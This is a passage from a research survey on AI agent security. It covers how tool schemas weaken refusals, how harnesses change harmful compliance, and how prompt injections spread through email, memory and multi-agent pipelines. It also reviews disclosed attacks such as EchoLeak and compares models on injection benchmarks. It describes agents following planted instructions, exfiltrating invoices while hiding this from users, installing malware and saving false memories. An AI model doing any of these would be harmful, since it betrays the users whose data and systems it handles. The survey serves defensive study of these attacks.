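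Mistral 7B broke no rules on ordinary requests but broke them on 76% of the ambiguous ones. These results answer the objection about wording, but they come from one task and two open models. The chat condition is also an easy test, because a chatbot with no means of transferring money could not have carried out the request even if it had agreed.

### The format of the tool descriptions

An agent's model receives descriptions of its tools in its context. These are usually in a schema, a structured block of text that lists each tool's name, purpose and arguments, and the type of value each argument takes. A weather tool's schema, for example, might specify that the city and the temperature unit are both text.

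Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that this format accounts for much of the effect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. To find out which part of the agent's context caused this, they added a role description, then instructions for using tools, then the tool schemas. At each stage they measured how well the refusal direction they had found in chat separated new harmful requests from harmless ones. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

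| Context | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool schemas added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Schemas rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schemas filled with meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The schemas caused the largest drop in every model, about 0.10 on average. Pan and colleagues give an average of 0.136, but they measure from chat, so their figure includes the drops that the earlier additions caused. Longer contexts alone did not explain the drop, since chat prompts padded to about the same length scored between 0.867 and 0.916.

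The last two rows show the effects of the descriptions' format and meaning separately. Rewriting the schemas as plain text kept the names, purposes and arguments but removed the brackets, nesting and types, and this recovered much of the loss. Keeping the format but replacing the words with invented ones had little effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action.

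These measurements are of hidden states, so they don't directly show how many refusals each change would restore. To test how the format affects behaviour, the researchers calculated the average change in Llama's hidden states when a schema replaced plain text, then subtracted it while the model was answering. With the context unchanged, refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5% and harmful calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. Doubling the strength of the subtraction made 77.5% of outputs unusable, so the method is useful for experiments but isn't a practical defence.

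### Judging the request before showing the schemas

Pan and colleagues turned the finding into a safeguard called SafeKeep, which needs no training and no access to the hidden states:

1. The harness gives the model the request with plain-text descriptions of the tools, and asks whether carrying it out would be unsafe.
2. If the model answers no, the harness passes the request to the ordinary agent with the original schemas.
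3. If the model answers yes, the harness blocks the tools and supplies the first words of a refusal, which the model then completes.

SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful AgentHarm requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A second safety check might have helped whatever the format, so the researchers also tested a version that kept the schemas during the judgment:

| Model | No safeguard | Judgment with schemas | Judgment with plain text |
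|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

The format made a very large difference for Llama and a large one for Qwen. For Gemini, most of the gain came from adding a judgment, regardless of format. GPT-5.4-mini refused more harmful requests when it judged them with schemas, but its overall accuracy was lower because it handled fewer harmless requests correctly. The schema explanation therefore fits the small open models much better than the commercial ones.

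SafeKeep raised overall accuracy from 60.9% to 79.6%, but it appears to have caused more mistakes on harmless requests. Half the test requests were harmless, and the accuracy figures and refusal rates together imply that the share of these handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%. SafeKeep also reduced the average success rate of injected instructions from 25.6% to 2.5%, but this was on a fixed set of attacks, which the attackers did not adapt to the safeguard.

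### Harm recognised, but not refused

Rodríguez and colleagues found little evidence that tools keep a model from detecting that a request is harmful. A direction they derived from chat prompts still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. In chat, the models refused even requests that scored as only mildly harmful along this direction, but with tools they usually refused only requests that scored much higher. Among the third of requests that scored lowest, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools, depending on the model.

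The refusals that remained with tools were also easier to break than those in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then searched for adversarial suffixes, with a limit of 40 search steps in each setting. For Qwen3-8B, they broke 92% of the refusals with tools and 25% of those in chat. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 25% and 0%. The comparison isn't exact because the search targeted a tool call in one setting and an answer in the other.

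Gupta and colleagues measured the signal along the refusal direction in five models. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of them, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Restoring the signal to its level in the chat version of the same request prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma, but only 34% in Command R, 24% in Qwen, 20% in Mistral and 13% in Llama, so its loss doesn't explain the whole problem. When restoring the signal did prevent an unsafe call, the model usually called no tool instead of making a safer call.

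Strengthening the signal further also prevented tool calls for harmless requests. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that prevented nearly all unsafe calls also prevented 87% to 90% of the harmless ones.

The refusal direction therefore seems to explain only part of the failure, but the researchers may not have found the best direction in every model. Removing their direction should have reduced refusals in chat, but it increased them in Qwen and Gemma. Only the direction for Command R passed the check that Arditi and colleagues use to exclude directions that change harmless answers too much. A better direction might restore more refusals.

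### Training models to refuse through their actions

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether text and tool calls are completely separate by checking whether training a model to refuse in words affects its calls. It used seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and a tool that fetches a web page. Before any further training, 33.6% of the calls the models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

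The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. After this training, three models called the tool less often for harmful requests, with drops of 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still called it for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Refusal training on text can therefore affect tool calls. In the other four models, the training damaged ordinary tool use, and two of them stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The experiment tried one training recipe, once per model, so a better recipe might work on more models.

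Fetching a page is also a mild action compared with sending money, so Nawal and colleagues judged the answers that followed. When a model made a call for a harmful request, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. Models could also give harmful answers without making a call. Mistral-7B did so for 59.5% of harmful requests, though it fetched the page for only 7.8%.

Another approach is to make refusal an action. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused AgentHarm tasks as plain tool-calling agents. Adding a safety-reasoning step and a refusal tool, without any training, raised refusals to more than 90% of harmful tasks. Before these additions, GPT-5's average harm score was only 0.11 even though it never refused, so an agent can fail to refuse and still do little of what the user asked.

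### When the harness changes the answer

A harness can also change whether a model gives a harmful answer in words. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. It used plain requests and several jailbreaks, including an adaptive attack that revises each request based on the model's previous answers. The table shows how much each harness raised or lowered the rate of harmful compliance, in percentage points, for the oldest and newest models.

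| Harness | GPT-5.2, plain request | GPT-5.2, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, plain request | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −20 | −2 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +20 | 0 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | +20 | 0 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | +6 | −2 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +2 | 0 | +6 |

DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's compliance with plain requests from 2% to 72%, while STELLA left it at 2%. GPT-6-Luna resisted plain requests in all five harnesses, but the adaptive attack succeeded more often in each of them than against the model alone. Each request accounts for two percentage points, and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once, so small differences mean little. They have not yet determined whether the instructions, the tools, the repeated calls to the model or something else caused the large differences.

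Not every harness has a large effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six leading models alone and in three general-purpose harnesses, across 60,112 scored evaluations. On average, two of the harnesses changed safety scores by less than 2 percentage points, and the third lowered them by 7.3. The third harness split questions into parts and often removed the multiple-choice options, which changed the question the model had to answer. On a test of whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The study's tests cover bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal, so they show little about harmful tool calls.

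A harness can also determine whether the model reads the rules. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of compliance with banking rules, qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. The choice of harness had a significant effect on two of the four models tested and almost none on a third.

### Model, harness or both

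The failure appears when a model receives tools, but it probably comes from the model rather than the tools or the harness. The tools in these experiments worked as specified, and their schemas were in the standard format that developers use. Models also responded very differently to the same setup. When Rodríguez and colleagues told models to use the tools, Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.6% of harmful requests and gpt-oss-20b refused 79.4%.

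Pan and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show most directly how the model and the harness interact. Changing the format of the tool descriptions restored much of the refusal signal without any change to the weights, and many of the refusals returned when the experimenters changed the hidden states but kept the context the same. The failure therefore depends on both. The underlying weakness is in the model, because its refusals depend on a format unrelated to whether a request is harmful, but the harness determines whether that weakness shows.

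This conclusion is best supported for small and medium-sized open models. Researchers need access to the hidden states to study the mechanism, so they have not shown that it is the same in the largest commercial models, and the results for GPT-5.4-mini suggest it may not be. The cause is still unknown for the scientific harnesses. But a developer who adds a tool or rewrites its description can alter what a model refuses without changing its weights, and chat tests would not reveal the difference.

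## How a manipulated output spreads through an agent's run

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the damage usually depends on what the user does with it. In an agent, the harness carries out the model's output and adds the result to the context for the model's next step, so one manipulated output can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Their test applications, built on GPT-4 and an older model, could search the web, handle email, look up contacts and store notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so the attacks affected no real systems. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in a web page that it read through the browser. In most cases, the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the conversation.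 Bing Chat's filter stopped jailbreaks that users typed, but not the same text in a web page.

The attackers did not need to plan every step. One hidden instruction told Bing Chat only to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat asked about the user's plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name.

### One email, step by step

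Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise new messages. One message comes from an attacker and contains a hidden request to find recent invoices and send them to an outside address. If the attack works, the run goes like this:

| Step | What the model contributes | What the software and permissions contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the context | It calls the tool that reads new messages, as the user wanted | The mailbox accepts messages from strangers, and the harness passes on the hidden text |
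| The output changes | It follows the stranger's request and writes a call to search for invoices | The harness offers a search tool that covers the whole mailbox |
| The harness acts | Nothing | It runs the search with the user's access rights |
| The result enters the next context | It writes a call to send the invoices | The email tool accepts any address and needs no approval |
| The user gets a reply | It summarises the messages and leaves out the invoices | The interface doesn't show tool calls |

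The model first goes wrong when it writes the search call, probably because it gives the email more authority than the email's role label should allow. The same mistake would do little harm in an agent that could not send email. After the search, the context contains the model's own call for the invoices as well as the attacker's request. Models tend to continue what they have started, so the second mistake may be more likely than the first.

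The last step matters because a user who gets a good summary has no reason to investigate. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted attacks in tool outputs for nine models, the newest from the time of GPT-4o. Attempts to steal information succeeded 78% to 99% of the time, and attempts to replace the user's task succeeded 9.5% to 51% of the time. Theft also disrupted the user's task less than replacement attempts did. GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 75.5% to 73.1% under theft, and from 78.2% to 49.4% under attempted replacement. Newer models resist simple injections better.

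### Breaking the attack into single calls

A researcher can test the invoice attack one model call at a time, using the threat snapshots that Bazinska and colleagues devised. The first snapshot contains the email and measures whether the model writes the search call. The second also contains that call and the invoices, and measures whether the model sends them. The researcher writes the earlier outputs into the second context by hand, so its score estimates how often the second step succeeds once the first has succeeded. For three steps, the chance that all succeed is

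P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

Suppose the model searches for the invoices in 10% of runs, sends them in 40% of those, and keeps quiet about it in 50% of those. The whole attack then succeeds in 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2% of runs.

An agent that reads a mailbox for months may encounter many such emails, and the attacker needs only one to work. If 100 emails each have an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The need for several steps makes any one email unlikely to work, but it protects an agent much less when the agent keeps reading new emails.

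Neither figure would be exact for a real agent. When steps depend on each other, multiplying their rates is correct only if each later rate comes from runs in which the earlier steps succeeded. Handwritten contexts only approximate those runs, since the model might have worded its earlier outputs differently. Bazinska and colleagues also assume, in their example of two trading agents, that an attacker who can get one chosen string into the first agent's report can get any attack into it.

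Multiplying the overall success rates of each step can badly misjudge how often a whole attack succeeds. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent personal agents emails designed to plant false memories. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the memory, its reply did not reveal this, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the inbox on a schedule, these conditions held in 73.2%, 73.2% and 71.4% of cases. Multiplying the three rates gives 38%, but all three conditions held together in 71.4% of cases, probably because Claude either recognised an attack and told the user or missed it altogether.

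Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. An automated attack that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison met the same three conditions on DeepSeek v4 Flash in 45%, 30% and 40% of cases. If the conditions were independent, about 5% of emails would be expected to meet all three, but none of the 20 did.

Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, we can only set limits on the overall success rate. In the Claude test, the three steps' failure rates add up to 82%, so if no two failures ever occurred in the same case, only 18% of attacks would succeed. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the overall rate would equal the lowest of the three success rates, 71.4%, which is the rate the test found.

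The calculation for many emails has the same problem. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, 100 copies of one email would help the attacker less than 100 varied ones. An early success could also make later ones more likely, for example by changing what the agent remembers.

### Text that the agent saves and reads again

An injected instruction normally loses its influence when it leaves the context. But if an agent saves it to memory, the harness can supply it again in a later session. The threat analyst David Kasabji warns that an agent may act on a planted falsehood weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

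Greshake and colleagues showed this with a GPT-4 application that could store notes. An injection made the model save part of the attack. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which reactivated the attack.

Saving text can also remove the evidence of where it came from. An email first enters the context labelled as a tool output. If the agent saves a sentence from it, the harness may load that sentence the next day with the user's preferences or the agent's own notes, without the label. Training the model to distrust tool outputs then offers little protection against that sentence.

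In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) give the example of an email that falsely claims a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it retrieves the attacker's address and sends the message there. Across five agents and four models, their attacks entered memory about 98% of the time and later affected the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

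The first figure reflects the software more than the models. According to Torres and colleagues, agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, so a hostile email can enter memory without the model obeying anything in it. The model matters more at the second stage, when it has to decide whether to act on what the harness has retrieved, though even then a model that uses a stored address is using the memory as intended.

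In the agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, the model decides what to save, so its judgment matters at both stages. The harness determines which later conversations a saved falsehood can affect. It loads some memory files into every session, so a false entry there can influence any of them. Entries in other stores matter only if the agent retrieves them.

The test used a real email server and inboxes that mixed one hostile email with harmless ones. GPT-5.4 fell for the whole attack in 87.5% of 56 cases when it checked email on a schedule, and in 75.0% when a user asked it to check. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 71.4% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model. The successful emails came from a model the researchers had trained to write them.

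These rates partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases. They first placed each of 200 false memories directly into an agent running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. The results therefore show how often an email can plant a memory already known to work. A typical falsehood would probably have less effect.

Users could often have caught the attack by asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. With that request, the full attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 fell to 1.8% in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. But the model still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so someone would have had to read the report and delete the entry.

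### Requests from another agent

Developers sometimes divide work between agents so that the one reading untrusted text has few permissions. This helps only if the agent with more permissions doesn't carry out whatever the first one passes on.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in three applications. Each application had an agent that could run commands on a computer, and the attacker wanted the agent to install malware.

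| Application | How the request reached the agent that ran commands | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The user typed it | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| One agent with a document collection | The agent retrieved a document with hidden text | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Two agents | The first agent retrieved the document and passed the request on | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 resisted the attack in the document but ran the malware when the instruction came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Users of the last two applications noticed nothing, because every model still answered their questions correctly.

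The 100% result is weaker evidence of a special trust in other agents than it appears. The second agent's instructions said that other agents would call on it for specific operations, so carrying out their requests was its job. It received the attack as a request, much as the single agent did when a user typed it, and 17 of the 18 models failed that test too. Only Llama 4 refused the user but obeyed the other agent. The models may have trusted the calling agent simply because nothing in the request showed that it originally came from a document.

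The percentages are also shares of models rather than of attempts. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts and called a model vulnerable if any one of them worked. They deliberately used minimal safety instructions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that the route exists, but not how often a current agent with stronger instructions would fail.

The software contributed a lot here, because the second agent could run any command and the first could send it any text. If the first agent had only been able to choose from a short list of harmless operations, the same manipulated output could not have installed anything.

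An injection can also spread between agents that belong to different people. Greshake and colleagues built an email application in which a hostile message made the model look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them. If a recipient also had an agent that read email, that agent could pass the message on. They called this a worm, after programs that copy themselves between computers. They demonstrated it only in their test application.

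### Output that runs on

Some attacks try to waste an agent's time rather than direct its actions. A model stops writing when it produces an end-of-output token. An injected instruction to do a long task first, or to keep checking something, can delay that token and prolong the agent's run.

The cost of an agent's run can grow much faster than its number of steps, because the harness resends the earlier text with each call. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on, for a total of 110,000 tokens over 10 steps and 10.1 million over 100. Reusing saved computation can reduce the bill, but it doesn't free the agent for other work.

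The model follows the instruction and fails to detect that the work is pointless, while the harness determines how long this can continue. A step limit ends the pointless work, but if the agent reaches the limit before finishing the user's task, the attacker has still stopped the service. Greshake and colleagues warn that saving such an instruction to memory could extend the disruption into later sessions.

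This route has less evidence behind it than the others. Bazinska and colleagues list floods of tokens and infinite loops among attackers' aims, but their denial-of-service test instead uses an entry in a chatbot's memory to make the model talk only about Winnie-the-Pooh.

Defenders have used planted text to waste hostile agents' time. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports tests in which deceptive prompts led attacking agents into decoys and dead ends. The prompts cut the success of attacks by up to 91% and raised the cost per successful attack 23-fold. Some of that increase may come from the lower success rate rather than from longer runs. If 91% fewer attacks succeed, the cost per success rises about 11-fold even when each attempt costs the same.

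### Disclosures and attacks in use

Researchers have shown that injected text can lead to stolen data in commercial products. In 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's email and files. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. When Copilot later retrieved the email, the model followed the instructions in it, gathered other data and put that data into a request the attacker could observe.

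The model's weakness in EchoLeak was that it followed instructions in retrieved text. The software gave the assistant broad access to the organisation's data and left a way to send requests out of the system. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak was demonstrated against a real product, but Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known attacks on customers.

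ShadowLeak, an attack also disclosed in 2025, used a similar combination against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own machines might not have detected the theft.

Some attacks on agents involve no mistake by the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. The extension waited for a user's click before starting certain built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was real. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The request looked genuine and reached Claude through the proper channel, so a model better at resisting injections would have followed it too.

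Attackers have also placed injections on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a site posing as the documentation for a Python library contained hidden text instructing coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, instructed agents to treat it as the authoritative site.

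Zscaler ran its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. The campaigns were real, but these payments happened in Zscaler's tests, so they don't show how many people lost money. The models that paid treated a false claim as true, and the agent's software let them spend money. The scam was as much a fraud as an injection, since the site also tried to cheat human developers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly judged the DeBank imitation legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model made that mistake when Zscaler supplied the genuine site.

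An injection can even come from a company whose tool the user chose to install. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer found in December 2026 that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages addressed to AI agents. The messages asked for information that the developer's queries didn't require: the computer's login name and network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and instructions.

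Alibaba Cloud said that the messages were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending countermeasures as prompts. It said a high rate of requests had triggered them, though the developer also got the message from a single request that carried the tool's identifying string. The developer's checks suggested that the messages came from Alibaba's own servers, not from a tampered copy of the tool.

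This injection was in use, but The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had handed over the data, so it is not evidence that a model failed. An agent would have leaked the data only if its model had complied and its harness had let it read the data and contact the address in the message. Verifying the sender would not have helped, because the message did come from Alibaba Cloud, which had the authority to answer the developer's queries but not to give the developer's agent a new task.

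## How much the choice of model changes an agent's security

A developer can often replace an agent's backbone model without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. Tests of whole agents don't show clearly how much this changes the agent's security, because the harness also affects the result. In the web-agent tests by Wu and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o in one harness and fewer in another. Bazinska and colleagues avoided this problem in their "backbone breaker benchmark" (b³) by taking everything the model receives at one moment in an agent's run and giving it to 34 models.

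### Ten applications and 210 attacks

The benchmark has ten applications, each with three levels of defence, for a total of 30 threat snapshots. At the first level, the system message contains minimal security instructions. The second level has a more detailed system message and, where relevant, additional harmless material in the context. The third adds a judge to the first level, using the same model for both the application and the judge.

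Bazinska and colleagues wanted attacks written for these applications and considered existing automated methods too weak, so they turned the applications into a game and recruited 947 players. They randomly assigned each player one of seven models for the whole game. After every attempt, the player saw the application's response and a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 75 opened the next level. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75.

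The researchers then selected the strongest attacks:

1. They sent every successful attack to all seven models again.
2. They averaged each attack's scores across the models and repetitions.
3. For each application and level, they kept the seven attacks with the highest averages.

That left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the total. Their mean score was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the public dataset. The researchers withheld the strongest attacks to limit misuse and make it harder for developers to train their models for the test. A company that tests its agent with only the public attacks could therefore conclude that the agent is much more secure than it is.

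Each application has 21 of the selected attacks, seven from each level. The researchers ran all 21 five times at each of the three levels, so every model produced 10 × 3 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 scored outputs.

### The vulnerability score

To combine these outputs into one number, the researchers average three times: over the repetitions of an attack, over the attacks on a snapshot, and over the snapshots. For a model *m* and a set of snapshots *T*, the vulnerability score is

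V(m, T) = (1/|T|) Σ_snapshots (1/|A|) Σ_attacks (1/N) Σ_runs s

Here |T| is the number of snapshots, |A| is the number of attacks on each, N is the number of runs, and *s* is the score of one output, from 0 (the attack failed completely) to 1 (it fully succeeded). Lower values of V are better.

Suppose a tiny version of the test has two snapshots, two attacks on each, and two runs per attack:

| Snapshot | Attack | Scores in the two runs | Average for the attack | Average for the snapshot |
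|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | A | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Travel planner | B | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| Cycling coach | C | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cycling coach | D | 0.4 and 0 | 0.2 | |

The model's vulnerability score is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. This does not mean that 30% of attacks succeeded, because attacks A and B have the same average even though A succeeded completely once and B only succeeded partly. The score also doesn't measure how often an agent would fail in ordinary use, where most of the text it reads contains no attack and few attacks are as strong as these.

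The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for each score by repeatedly resampling the outputs for each attack. These intervals account for the randomness in a model's answers but not for how the score might change with different attacks or applications, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Which models were safer

Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning had the best score, followed by the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and then Haiku without it. Bazinska and colleagues could compare model sizes in six families. Without reasoning, larger models were not significantly safer than smaller ones, and some were less safe. With reasoning, larger models did modestly better, but most of that gain came between the smallest models and the next size up.

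Reasoning made more difference. The researchers tested some models with and without it, allowing 2,048 tokens of reasoning or choosing a medium setting. Most became safer with reasoning. The exceptions were two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which became less safe.

Newer models were generally more secure than their predecessors, and so were models that tended to score higher on a separate index of agent abilities. The researchers suggest that capable models follow instructions better and are less likely to confuse the developer's instructions with outside text. But the two most capable models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th in security. Greater ability can also help an attacker. For example, GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read.

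The best model overall was also the best at each of the three defence levels, but the ranking changed much more between types of task. Bazinska and colleagues distinguish six types by whether the attack arrives directly or indirectly and what it does to the output. An attack may change what the model writes, trigger a tool call, extract confidential text from the context, or make the service useless. A model that keeps its system message secret may still be easy to steer into a harmful tool call, so a developer choosing a model for an email agent should give more weight to its scores on indirect attacks than to its overall rank.

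### Limits of the comparison

The researchers' choice of attacks may exaggerate how much newer models have improved. Players wrote the attacks against seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers kept the attacks that worked best on those seven, so other models faced attacks that weren't written for them. Claude Haiku 4.5's advantage over Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore come partly from being a better model and partly from players having practised on the older one. The researchers report that other ways of selecting attacks barely changed the ranking, although attack quality mattered more than anything else they varied.

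The benchmark covers only single calls to a model. A model that does badly on it will probably do badly in longer runs too, but one that does well could still fail later in a run, when its context includes its own earlier mistakes.

The benchmark also does not measure usefulness, so a model that returned an empty answer to every input would get a perfect score of zero. In a test by the security company Reco, two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, earned almost the same safety scores, but Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus only 1%. Opus usually pointed out the injected instruction and explained why it would not follow it.

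An empty response may come from a filter rather than from the model. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, and Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If such safeguards caused Fable 5's empty responses, Reco's test partly measured Anthropic's filters.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between closed and open-weight models in b³. Closed models took the top places, but their providers may have filtered inputs and outputs, while the open-weight models ran without such filters. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, still scored 0.34, better than GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

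Five of the seven researchers worked for Lakera, which sells security products for AI applications, and the other two worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Lakera has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection, but it has no obvious reason to favour one model over another. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the method, but they can't reproduce the ranking exactly without the withheld attacks.

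### The disagreement about reasoning

Bazinska and colleagues note that their result on reasoning contradicts the conclusions of Zou and colleagues, who studied a large red-teaming competition for AI agents in 2025. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

b³ compares the same model with reasoning turned on and off, so differences in training between models can't explain the result. The comparison's weakness is that the attacks were chosen in advance. Competitors in a red-teaming contest can read a model's responses and revise their attacks, and reasoning that detects a familiar attack may not detect the revised version. Attackers can also forge reasoning, as Ye and colleagues did. Both results could therefore be right about the attacks they cover.

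Zheng and colleagues' results on longer reasoning and Ri and colleagues' results on refusals also suggest that more computation at answer time has limited benefits. Neither study tested adaptive injection attacks on agents, so they don't resolve the disagreement.

Reasoning does not guarantee security, even in a stronger model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning as an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, attackers who were allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time when no extra safeguards were on. The figures don't show whether reasoning made the model more or less secure.

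### Tests of current models

The models in b³ date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since made large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI therefore trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to find new attacks.

*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, compares current models on harder attacks. It uses realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks based on ones PromptArmor has found in real products. The attackers' aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and making unauthorised changes. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, apparently with five runs per case.

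Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. The 95% margins of error are between 2.2 and 4.2 percentage points. The difference between Carbon and Fable is probably real, but the differences between the two Gemini models, and between Astra and Fable, are too small for this test to confirm. The test does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

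The choice of model made an enormous difference across the whole list, since attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded 91.4% of the time. The results also allow a rough check of whether newer models are safer:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% | Muse Wonder: 15.2% |
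| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 22.4% | Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |

The first four developers' later models did much better than their earlier ones, although some of these pairs also differ in size or price. The changes for Alibaba and Z.ai are within the margin of error. Moonshot's later model did clearly worse, so anyone who upgrades an agent's model should retest the agent rather than assume it has become safer.

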